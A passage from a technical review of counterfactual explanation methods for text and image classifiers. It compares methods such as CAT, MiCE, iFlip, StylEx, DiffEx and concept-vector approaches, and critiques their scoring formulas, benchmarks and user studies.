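| Fluency | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Words changed, at −2 each | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Total | −4.55 | −2.45 |

"Supplier" has the best score, and the explanation lists no attributes. "Investor" flips the prediction more firmly and would have given the reader a sensible label, "+money", but the penalty for that label far outweighs the gain from the firmer flip. Even the unedited headline, which doesn't flip the prediction, would score −3.05 and beat "investor".

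This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. If the detector scores are probabilities, the largest change adds at most 1 point, and each reported attribute subtracts 3. The first two terms therefore total at most −2 for an edit that moves one attribute past the threshold, and at least 0 for an edit that moves none. The first edit can score higher overall only if it has an advantage in the other terms, such as 0.4 more probability for the new class. So the printed formula favours edits that leave nothing to report, contrary to its stated aim. Chemmengath and colleagues searched for $\beta$ between 1 and 5, but no value in that range solves the problem, because even at 1 the penalty for one attribute equals the most that the largest change can add. Penalising only the second and later attributes would come much closer to what they intended.

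The published examples don't fit this reading of the formula. Chemmengath and colleagues list 31 of CAT's edits in two tables. Each has at least one label, and the average is just under three. The six labels on the Kazaa headline would carry a penalty of 18 points. If all the scores were probabilities, the other terms could offset at most 7 of those points. Any one-word edit without labels would then have scored better than "Salary", even one that left the prediction at sci-tech.

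Some of the scores were probably not probabilities. According to the appendix, the team measured fluency by the average raw score that BERT gave the new words, and raw scores can exceed 1. If the classifier's scores were also raw, a decisive flip could add many points, and a penalty of 3 per attribute would matter much less. The search may also have rarely found an edit without labels, given that a Newsgroups score only has to move by 0.05. In either case, the labels would be by-products of the flip rather than targets of the search. Raw detector scores would make the formula workable, since the largest change could then exceed 3, but thresholds of 0.3 and 0.05 would be oddly small for raw scores.

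The program may also differ from the printed formula. The formula is the same in the preprint and the published paper, and the paper links to code for MiCE, a rival method, but not for CAT, so it is unclear which of these explanations is right.

### CAT compared with GYC and MiCE

GYC, short for "Generate Your Counterfactuals", steers GPT-2, a language model that writes from left to right. It learns small changes to GPT-2's stored record of the preceding words, with one part of the training keeping the new text close to the input and another keeping it from being identical. MiCE, short for "Minimal Contrastive Editing", blanks out the words that most affect the prediction and fills the gaps with T5, another language model, which first has to be fine-tuned on texts from the task. All three methods edited the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" until the classifier moved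 it from sci-tech to business:

| Method | Counterfactual |
|---|---|
| GYC | Movie Studios to sue juveniles psychiatrically |
| MiCE | Movie Studios to sue illegal film - Investors |
| CAT | Movie Studios to sue illegal film tax traders |

GYC and MiCE let the user choose the new class, while CAT accepts whichever class its search reaches. This is convenient, but the resulting edit may not address what the user wants to know. For example, a classifier trained on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, labeled the airline Air Cargo Mongolia a "plant". Somebody investigating this mistake would want to know why the label wasn't "company", but CAT changed "airline" to "newspaper", which changed the label to "written work".

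Chemmengath and colleagues compared the methods on 500 texts from each of four datasets, using four measures. The flip rate is the share of texts for which the edit changes the prediction. Edit distance is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the input. Content kept is the cosine similarity between vectors representing the original and edited texts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Fluency compares how well GPT-2 predicts the two texts, and 1 means the edited text is as fluent as the original.

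GYC's code works only with certain classifiers, so the first comparison uses a small network that ignores word order:

| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Edit distance | Content kept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GYC | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Yelp | GYC | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1.32 |
| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| DBpedia | GYC | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.33 |
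| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Natural language inference | GYC | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

GYC produced no valid counterfactuals for natural language inference, possibly because the texts are longer. The comparison with MiCE uses classifiers built on RoBERTa, a much larger network:

| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Edit distance | Content kept | Fluency |
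|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | MiCE | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Yelp | MiCE | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| DBpedia | MiCE | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Natural language inference | MiCE | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| | CAT | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

CAT's main advantage over MiCE is that it makes much smaller edits. On AG News, it changes about one word in five, while MiCE changes about two in five. MiCE already flips nearly every prediction except on DBpedia, and its edited text on AG News is closer to the original in fluency. In a test of ten explanations, CAT took 2.37 seconds on average, GYC took 10.69 and MiCE took 1.17, adjusted for input length. MiCE's time excludes fine-tuning.

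CAT does well at finding small edits that flip the prediction, but none of the four measures tests whether the attribute labels are correct. Shuffling the names of the 42 attributes, for example by labeling the cryptography detector "weddings", would not change the edits CAT chooses or any number in the two tables.

### The two user studies

The user studies come closer to testing the labels, because participants saw them. Chemmengath and colleagues recruited volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics. Participants saw a headline, an edited version of it and the class the classifier gave the edited version. They then guessed the class of the original headline, choosing one of the four AG News classes or "can't tell".

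| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 38 |
| Methods compared | GYC, CAT, CAT without attributes | MiCE, MiCE without fine-tuning, CAT, CAT without attributes |
| Headlines per method | 7 | 5 |

They also rated each method from 1 to 5 for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability.

The important comparison is between CAT and the version without attributes. Chemmengath and colleagues plot the accuracies as bars without giving the numbers, and their descriptions leave some doubt about how much the labels helped. In the introduction, they write that participants found the task easier with CAT than with any other method, including CAT without attributes. In the results section, they report that both versions clearly beat GYC, but they seem to describe the two as performing similarly in the second study. The ratings are less ambiguous, since participants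 rated CAT higher than the version without attributes on all four questions in both studies.

The labels clearly made the explanations more popular, but it is less certain that they made people more accurate. The ratings also have a weakness, because the instructions for the first study told participants that one of the three methods, "Explainer B", gave extra information about subtopics. One participant in the second study praised "the additional info". The two versions of CAT also differ in more than the labels, because removing the attribute terms from the formula changes which edit is chosen. For the headline "Global server sales on the rise", CAT replaced "server" with "ticket", while the version without attributes replaced it with "drug". Showing the same edits with and without labels would have isolated the labels' effect.

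The task itself is a bigger problem, because participants guessed the class of a headline they could read, and a headline's wording often suggests its class without any explanation. A careful participant could also rule out the class of the edited version, leaving three options. Chemmengath and colleagues had no comparison group that saw only the headline, so we can't tell how much any of the explanations added. Some participants also weren't sure what the task was. One asked whether to guess "the category of the article or the possible prediction of the method".

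A better test of understanding is whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's output on an input they haven't seen. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies such a test to language models' explanations of their own answers. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 took the reader's place and tried to predict a model's answers to altered questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

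| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the reader made a guess | 62% | 94% |
| Correct predictions, out of all questions | 48% | 71% |
| Correct predictions, out of the guesses made | 77% | 76% |

The apparent large improvement in the second row comes from the reader guessing more often, and its guesses were no more accurate than before. CAT's participants could also decline to guess, so labels might likewise raise their scores by making them confident enough to answer. But people may behave differently from GPT-3.5, and the explanations in this experiment were written reasoning, not lists of attributes.

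### Language models as editors

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly had a general-purpose language model make the whole edit. The simplest version of FIZLE, a 2024 method, instructs a model such as GPT-4 to change the text as little as possible so that the classifier gives a different answer. A second version has the model pick out the important words before editing them. Neither version needs a formula like CAT's or access to the classifier's internals.

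McAleese and Keane tested both versions with GPT-4-Turbo on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. A BERT classifier predicts whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative in one dataset, and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question in the other. They compared FIZLE with three other methods. Like CAT, CLOSS uses a BERT-style model to propose plausible words, but it estimates each word's effect from the classifier's derivatives. HotFlip also uses derivatives but considers every word in the vocabulary, plausible or not. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on sentences paired with counterfactuals. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the words in a text, so a lower value usually means more natural wording.

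| Method | Flip rate, film reviews | Perplexity, film reviews | Flip rate, questions | Perplexity, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 653 | 0.88 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 489 | 0.99 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 139 | 0.39 | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 0.88 | 277 | 0.42 | 69 |
| FIZLE, two steps | 0.85 | 312 | 0.26 | 80 |

GPT-4-Turbo did almost as well as CLOSS on film reviews, where swapping one opinion for another is usually enough to flip the prediction. On the question task it flipped fewer than half of the predictions, and it did worse when it picked out the important words first. McAleese and Keane suggest that on some tasks nobody can reliably tell which words matter to the classifier without using its derivatives.

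A language model may also change the right answer without changing the classifier's answer. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) distinguishes rewritten texts used as new training data, which have to change the true label, from explanations, which have to change the prediction. If GPT-4 rewrites a sentence so that it no longer answers the question, and BERT still classifies it as an answer, the table lists the attempt as a failure even though it has found a mistake by the classifier. Whether the true label has changed is a matter for human judgement, but researchers now often use the same language model to write the edit and check the label. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) examines the reliability of this practice with a user study. Explaining a particular classifier doesn't require such a judge, because running the classifier shows whether its prediction has changed.

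Giving the language model information about the classifier can improve its edits. *FitCF* (2025) gives it the words that matter most to the prediction, along with worked examples. This flipped predictions more often than Polyjuice and an older word-substitution method did, though on AG News one of the language models made larger edits than Polyjuice. The smallest model tested, Llama3-8B, did best overall. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, generally did worse, which *FitCF* attributes to the larger model's better grasp of context.

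Another way is to let the language model try again. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, run the classifier on each edit and, if the prediction hasn't flipped, return the text to the language model with feedback. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, a written critique by the language model, or a combination. The loop stops at the first success. This is what they found for a BERT classifier of AG News texts, with LLaMA3.3-70B as the editor:

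| Method | Flip rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, simple | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Influential words and examples in the prompt (CGG) | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Repeated revision without feedback from the classifier (Causal What-Ifs) | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 0.98 | 0.46 |

Most of the gain seems to come from checking and retrying rather than from the content of the feedback. With a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B, FIZLE flipped 31% of the AG News predictions. The iFlip loop flipped 74% with no feedback, 79% when the feedback listed random words as important, and 80% when it listed words identified by SHAP, a standard method for measuring influence. Stopping at the first success also mattered, because further revision sometimes undid a flip. In a user study with only three participants and ten AG News examples, iFlip scored 5.1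 out of 6 for overall quality, compared with 2.7 for CGG and 2.9 for FIZLE.

The high flip rates come with lower similarity to the original text. CAT's edits on AG News kept a similarity of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for iFlip. The figures aren't directly comparable, since iFlip was tested with a different similarity model and on whole news items with titles and descriptions. But a similarity of about 0.5 suggests that the language model often rewrote much of the text, and Wang and colleagues report that it tended to rephrase entire sentences even when the feedback named particular words. If CAT's detectors scored such a rewrite, they would probably report many changed attributes, most of them unrelated to the flip. Researchers who use language-model edits to estimate the causal effect of a single attribute face the same problem.

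The classifier can also be a language model that edits its own inputs. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on film reviews and natural language inference. Each model classified a text, edited it to try to change its own answer, and then classified the result. Larger models succeeded more often. The correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. In *FitCF*, by contrast, the largest model was one of the weaker editors, but the tasks and methods differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

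Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the models edited the words that people consider important. Human annotators had marked the passages that justify the right answer, and the measure is the share of a model's edits that fall inside those passages:

$$\mathrm{ESMP} = \frac{\text{edits inside marked passages}}{\text{all edits}}$$

Larger models scored higher on this as well. When the researchers had a model name the key evidence before editing, its edits became smaller and fell inside the marked passages more often. People would probably find these edits more convincing, but they flipped the model's answer less often. Editing in the same conversation as the original classification, without naming the evidence first, gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings.

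## Changing the attributes of an image

Even the smallest edit to a headline changes a word that a reader can identify, but slightly shifting some pixel values in a photograph can flip a classifier's prediction without changing anything a person could name. Researchers call such a pixel change an *adversarial attack*. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out that attacks and counterfactual explanations share the goal of flipping the prediction with as little change as possible. A search based only on a flip and a short distance, as in McAleese and Keane's formula, will therefore tend to return faint noise when the input is an image.

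Generative models, which are networks that produce realistic images, help to rule out such answers. Many of them build each image from a list of numbers called its *latent code*. A small change to the code of a face usually gives another realistic face, perhaps with a wider smile, so people can at least see what changed.

ACE, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, uses a *diffusion model*, which has learned to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. It looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

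$$L(F(x'), y') + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

where $F$ adds some noise to the image and lets the diffusion model remove it, and $L$ is small when the classifier assigns the result to the new class $y'$. Fine patterns don't survive the filter, so the edit has to alter something coarser, such as the mouth. The filter sometimes alters other things as well, for example the hairstyle when the target is a smile. ACE therefore finds the regions that changed most and restores the rest from the original photograph.

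The result is an image with no labels for the attributes that changed. To get a list such as "+makeup, −bangs", researchers either name the attributes before the search or find which changes affect the classifier's prediction and name them afterwards.

### Attributes that may only increase

In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) use named attributes to extend the pertinent negatives of Dhurandhar and colleagues, who explained a handwritten 3 by the line that would turn it into a 5. Adding to a digit means brightening black pixels, but in a colour photograph no pixel value means "empty". Luss and colleagues therefore define addition through attribute detectors $g_1, \dots, g_k$. An edit adds something if at least one detector's score rises and none falls.

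The search runs over latent codes $z$. A generator $D$ turns each code into an image $x' = D(z)$, and the method minimises

$$\gamma \sum_i \max\{g_i(x_0) - g_i(x'),\, 0\} + \beta \sum_i |g_i(x')| - c \cdot \min\Big\{\max_{j \neq t_0} f_j(x') - f_{t_0}(x'),\, \kappa\Big\} + \eta \|x_0 - x'\|_2^2 + \nu \|z_0 - z\|_2^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $z_0$ its code and $t_0$ its predicted class. The first term penalises any attribute whose score falls, and the second is meant to keep the number of added attributes small. The third rewards a higher score for some other class than for $t_0$, up to a margin $\kappa$. The last two keep the new image and its code close to the originals.

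The program takes 1,000 small steps downhill and checks for a flip. If it has found none, it multiplies $c$ by 10 to put more weight on the flip; otherwise it halves $c$. After nine rounds it keeps the flipped image whose code is closest to the original.

For faces, the classifier has eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. Luss and colleagues chose eleven attributes from the labels of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They left out the attributes that define the classes, since explaining a smile by a smile would be useless. These are their five main examples ("bangs" are a fringe):

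| Original class | New class | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Young man, smiling | Old woman, smiling | +brown hair, +makeup, +bangs |
| Young woman, smiling | Old woman, smiling | +oval face |
| Young woman, not smiling | Young man, not smiling | +single hair colour, −bangs |
| Young woman, not smiling | Young woman, smiling | +makeup, +oval face |
| Old man, not smiling | Old man, smiling | +high cheekbones |

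The "−bangs" in the third row breaks the rule that attributes may only increase. Luss and colleagues explain that the formula penalises removals but doesn't rule them out. Their weights, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both set to 100, suggest a further reason. Suppose the bangs score falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The first term rises by 70 and the second falls by 70, so the total doesn't change, whereas raising a score by the same amount adds 70. With these weights, the formula penalises adding attributes more than removing them. Setting $\beta$ to zero avoids the problem, and Luss and colleagues report that they had to try this for the faces.

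The weights also affect which explanation the search produces. For the man in the first row, a search that penalised only the distance between codes added three attributes and changed both age and sex. When Luss and colleagues penalised the number of attributes instead, the search added only one attribute to the same photograph, and the classifier's new prediction was a young man who isn't smiling.

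"Oval face" appears twice, as a reason for looking older and as a reason for smiling. Luss and colleagues suggest that a face becomes more oval when the cheekbones rise, which could explain the smile but not the age. The "oval face" detector was also right on only 63.7% of 1,000 test images, compared with 93.5% for grey hair, and would have failed the cut-off of 0.7 that Abid and colleagues applied to their detectors. "High cheekbones" has a more accurate detector (84.5%), but if smiling raises the cheekbones, explaining a smile by "+high cheekbones" is nearly circular.

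Luss and colleagues also explained a classifier of seven kinds of skin lesion, for which they had no labelled attributes. They trained an autoencoder with 32 latent numbers that were encouraged to vary independently, examined what each one controlled, and kept ten that affected size, roundness, darkness or the border. Making one melanoma rounder changed the prediction to nevus, an ordinary mole, which agrees with medical knowledge because melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. But the researchers chose the ten numbers because they seemed relevant to lesions, so the explanations were bound to sound medical. The term "addition" also means little here, because somebody has to decide which end of a scale counts as presence, and "rounder" and "more oval" both appear as additions, as do "lighter" and "darker".

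For small greyscale pictures of clothing, the attributes were sleeve length, waist size, heel length and the amount of material in a shoe. Adding a heel changed the prediction from sneaker to ankle boot. Other explanations refer to features outside these four, such as a missing connection between the legs of a pair of trousers. "Single hair colour", used to explain a change to a face, isn't among the eleven face attributes either. Somebody probably looked at the finished pictures and described what had changed, so even when a method starts from a list of attributes, people can end up naming the changes afterwards.

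In two surveys of 100 people each, information technology workers rated explanations of face classifications. They found the method of Luss and colleagues slightly more useful than LIME and Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps. The second survey showed that most of this advantage came from the named additions. Luss and colleagues think this is because words leave nothing to interpret. As with CAT, the ratings don't show whether the labels are true.

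### Finding the directions first

A list of attributes is hard to write for images such as retinal photographs, where people may not know what matters. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) first find changes that affect the classifier's output and leave naming them until afterwards. Their method, StylEx, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator improves by making images that the second network mistakes for real ones. In StylEx, the generator has a set of internal numbers, called StyleSpace, each of which tends to control one visible property.

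An ordinary generator may ignore details that matter to the classifier. StylEx therefore trains the generator together with an encoder, which turns a real photograph $x$ into a code, and gives the generator the classifier's output for that photograph. The generator has to rebuild the photograph as $x'$, with an added penalty

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\,\big]$$

which is zero when the classifier's output $C$ is the same for the copy and the original. If the generator leaves out a lesion that the classifier depends on, the penalty grows.

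The search then goes through these steps:

1. Raise and lower every StyleSpace number, one at a time, on photographs that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. Discard numbers that raise the class's score in both directions.
3. Keep the number and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the photographs on which this one change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

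The fourth step keeps the list short but can leave out attributes that the classifier uses. If a second attribute affects only photographs that the first has already accounted for, it won't be listed.

To see whether the attributes matter, the researchers changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counted the flips:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
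| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas, because a generator trained without it produced only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 changes to flip 94% of the predictions.

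*Explaining in Style* also tests whether people name the attributes consistently. People watched animations of one attribute changing and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age. For all but one of the attributes tested, every description had a word in common. The researchers limited this test to faces, cats and dogs because ordinary people know what to call their parts.

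### Biology or confounding

Medical images need expert namers. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They showed the results to a panel that included an eye doctor or a radiologist, social scientists and machine learning engineers. The clinicians proposed what each attribute was, and the panel discussed why it might help the classifier. Some of its interpretations were:

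| Change to the image | Effect on the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract more likely | Known sign of cataract |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin more likely | Probably confounding, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| Thicker pale ring around the cornea | High blood sugar less likely | The ring comes with age, and the sickest older patients may have left the screening programme |
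| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar more likely | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |

The eyeliner is probably a shortcut the classifier learned rather than a false attribution. Drawing it on changed the prediction, so the explanation is correct that the classifier responds to it. Lang and colleagues found that eyeliner also raised the estimated probability that the patient was female. They recommend dealing with the confounding before considering such a classifier for use.

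Lang and colleagues stress that the panel's reasons are hypotheses. Some of them could fit opposite findings. In the results section, Lang and colleagues report that the classifier rates X-rays as more abnormal when they look over-exposed (darker), but they write under-exposed in the abstract and low exposure in the discussion. The panel suggested that hospitals often X-ray sicker patients with portable machines, whose images vary more in exposure. This would account for an effect in either direction, so it can't help a reader decide which version is right.

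Something similar happened with a classifier that predicts race. A higher collarbone made it less likely to label a patient Black. Portable X-rays tend to show higher collarbones, and the panel expected Black patients to have more portable X-rays because they are hospitalised at higher rates. A higher collarbone would then have made the label more likely. The panel then pointed out that white patients made up a larger share of the portable images in this dataset. That may be the reason, but the panel suggested it only after its first expectation had failed.

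Lang and colleagues intended to explain only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, to make sure they had learned something relevant to the task, but the classifiers for smoking and high blood sugar scored about 0.71 and 0.70. For some attributes, the experts could see the image change but couldn't describe or explain the change.

### Editing by text prompt

DiffEx goes back to naming the attributes first, but has a model write the list. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) show a vision-language model a few images from a domain, and it produces a tree of attributes. For example, "beard" comes under mouth features, and "goatee" under "beard". A diffusion model that follows text instructions then makes each edit. This method doesn't require training a new generator for each classifier, and the edits can cover whole scenes such as streets or meals.

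Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx searches the tree from the top. It scores an attribute $s$ by the classifier's average output after the edit,

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i, s)\big)$$

where $g$ is the editing model. It keeps the few highest-scoring branches, then tries their subtypes and retains those that score higher than the parent. This saves time, but DiffEx never tests a subtype whose parent scored too low.

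A collar made a pet classifier much more likely to predict "dog", possibly because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. Adding a tractor to an image of a place shifted another classifier's prediction towards "rural". Some attributes mattered mainly in combination. Changing lip colour and eye makeup together shifted the age classifier's prediction strongly towards "young", while either change alone had little effect.

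The automatic lists contain some poor entries. For a classifier that separates healthy leaves from sick ones, DiffEx names "disease presence" as an important attribute. That explanation is circular, a problem Luss and colleagues avoided by leaving class labels off their list. The automatic list for retinal disease includes "glaucoma" and "cataract", which are diagnoses rather than features to look for in an image.

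Kazimi and colleagues report a study with 35 people in which 88.4% of answers correctly identified the edited attribute of a bird with DiffEx, compared with 76.5% with StylEx. But participants saw the attribute's name next to the picture in the DiffEx condition and only the picture in the StylEx condition, so the comparison provides little evidence that DiffEx's edits are easier to recognize.

### One edit, several attributes

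In another study, 50 people rated how well DiffEx's edits avoided unrelated changes. The average rating was 3.2 out of 5 for both faces and birds. Kazimi and colleagues conclude that the edits kept unrelated changes small, but a score near the middle of the scale suggests that raters often noticed such changes. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that entangled edits could affect the classifier's score.

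Jeanneret and colleagues counted how many face attributes changed when several earlier methods made edits meant to change a smile or an apparent age. They used a separate network to detect the attributes before and after each edit. The average ranged from 2.8 to 4.6, depending on the method, and ACE was at or near the low end. These counts probably include the target attribute and changes that naturally accompany it, such as cheekbones rising with a smile.

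Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, don't want to remove the accompanying changes. They see these changes as a sign that the edited faces are distributed more realistically, since attributes also go together in real life. That is reasonable if the question is how the classifier treats the kinds of people who are likely to exist. But a label such as "+bald" is misleading if the edit also made the person look older and the classifier responded to the age.

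Entanglement can follow from the demand for a small change. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w \cdot z + b$ from an image's internal representation $z$ and changes its answer when the score crosses zero. The shortest step that reaches the boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{w \cdot z + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

This step runs along $w$, so it changes each cue the classifier uses in proportion to that cue's weight. If the classifier uses hair colour and sex, both change.

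Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested this on classifiers they had trained to depend on two cues. One classifier had to recognise blond hair, but the person's sex also indicated the correct label in 98% of its training photographs. A diffusion autoencoder (DAE), which moves the image straight across the decision boundary, changed hair colour, sex and makeup in a single edit.

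Their own method, DiDAE, moves the representation along one concept vector at a time, as far as the highest or lowest value found in real data, and then uses a diffusion model to generate the edited image. The table gives percentages for the blond-hair classifier. The first column counts flips but discounts adversarial ones. Sparsity is higher when an edit changes fewer things. The last column is the share of the classifier's remaining error that was removed by retraining it on the counterfactuals. The figures for DiME and SCE come from single runs.

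| Method | Flips | Sparsity | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| DiME | 19.5 | 47.4 | 16.0 |
| FastDiME | 8.4 | 35.3 | 13.1 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 58.9 | 61.1 | 35.5 |

SCE flips nearly every prediction, but often by painting unnatural textures on the face. DiDAE makes cleaner edits but flips fewer predictions. Bender and colleagues explain that this trade-off is hard to avoid when a classifier relies on two cues about equally. As an invented example, suppose blond hair and a female face each add 1 to the score for "blond", while dark hair and a male face each subtract 1. A blond woman scores 2. Darkening her hair brings the score to 0, which is on the boundary, so whether the prediction flips is a matter of chance. Changing both cues brings the score to −2, a clear flip, but the picture doesn't show how much each cue contributed. A method that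 reports only single-attribute flips could therefore miss both cues, even though the classifier depends on them.

An edit that changes one attribute in the representation may not carry over to the picture drawn from it. Bender and colleagues therefore run the classifier on the finished picture and measure whether the intended attribute changed in the requested direction. They tested this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, which they had deliberately made dependent on water jets. Editing the water jet attribute in the representation flipped 444 predictions, of which 92 passed both checks. Edits along a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" flipped 309, of which 4 passed. The checks do not test whether anything else in the picture changed. On ordinary photographs of railway cars, edits along a direction named "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene.

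### Naming before and naming afterwards

A fixed list of attributes is likely to have gaps, so one approach is to write a new list for each image. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) does this for a classifier that separates private photographs from public ones. Its method, DeX, uses one language model to describe the photograph and another to reduce the description to tags such as "woman" and "romantic moment". DeX then subtracts up to three tags at a time from the image's representation, without generating a new image, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

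According to Baia and Cavallaro, an earlier method that used a fixed list gave repetitive explanations that named things not in the photograph. Their own tags avoid this, but a description rarely mentions blur or compression, so the tags would not reveal a classifier's reliance on either. Removing a tag also affects related ones. When they subtracted "baby", the image's similarity to "one year old" also fell.

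Naming attributes after finding them can catch a cue that nobody expected, such as the eyeliner, but the name chosen can mislead. A report could have called the eyeliner attribute "eyelid contrast", which sounds like a medical sign and would not worry a hospital. The person choosing the name usually knows what the classifier is for and often wants the attribute to make sense.

Automatic naming avoids that motive, but the names are often wrong. In Bender and colleagues' railway example, two directions called "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for telling freight cars from passenger cars. Another, called "tracks", produced a view down a receding line, often with no car, which the classifier labelled a freight car. These errors were visible in pictures from before and after each edit, but the paper's first author was the one who looked at the pictures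 and decided which directions were shortcuts.

The naming test in *Explaining in Style* suggests that it would be better to collect descriptions from several people independently. The procedure would be stronger if they didn't know what the classifier predicts. Someone who sees only that a line along the eyelid gets darker will probably write "eyeliner", even if that casts doubt on a test for anaemia.

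## Explaining mistakes by shifting concepts inside the network

Drawing a changed photograph requires a generative model, which may make unintended changes to the picture. Conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), a method by Abid and colleagues, instead alters the list of numbers that a network computes from a photograph and reports how much of each concept it added or removed. CCE explains mistakes, so the user has to supply the right answer. If a classifier labels a zebra as an African hunting dog, CCE looks for changes in concepts that would make the prediction "zebra", such as more stripes and fewer polka dots.

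### Moving along a concept vector

A concept detector's score is $c \cdot b(x) + \phi$, where $b(x)$ is the network's internal list of numbers for the image $x$ and $c$ is the concept vector. Because $c$ has length one, adding $s \cdot c$ to $b(x)$ raises the score by $s$. The rest of the network, $t$, turns the list into a probability for each class, so running $t$ on the altered list shows what the classifier would predict with more of the concept.

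An older method from 2018, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), uses only a tiny step. It measures how fast the output for class $k$ rises as the list moves along the concept vector:

$$S = \nabla t_k(b(x)) \cdot c$$

If $S$ is positive, adding a little more of the concept would raise the score of class $k$. TCAV counts how often this happens across many images of a class, so it can show that stripes matter for zebras in general but not why the network misclassified a particular image of a zebra.

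Both methods assume that the vector stands for the concept in its name. *Probing the Probes* tests this assumption on 148 kinds of object. For horses, the researchers trained an ordinary detector on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free pictures that this detector had mistaken for pictures of horses, and trained a second detector to recognise those, without ever showing it a horse. Across all 148 objects, detectors trained on such mistakes were right 74% of the time on test pictures with and without the real object, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The 74% average would pass the cut-off of 0.7 that Abid and colleagues use.

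The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the ordinary detector selected the pictures used to train the second detector. Even so, a "horse" vector probably encodes much of what usually surrounds horses. The vector also depends on the pictures chosen for comparison. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) warns that TCAV's results can vary between runs because each draws a different random set of these pictures, which makes it hard to tell a real effect from sampling noise.

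### How CCE chooses concepts

CCE gives a weight $w_i$ to each concept $i$ in its bank, the 168 concepts whose detectors passed the accuracy check. It looks for the weights that minimise

$$L\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \|w\|_1 + \beta \|w\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i^{\min} \le w_i \le w_i^{\max}$$

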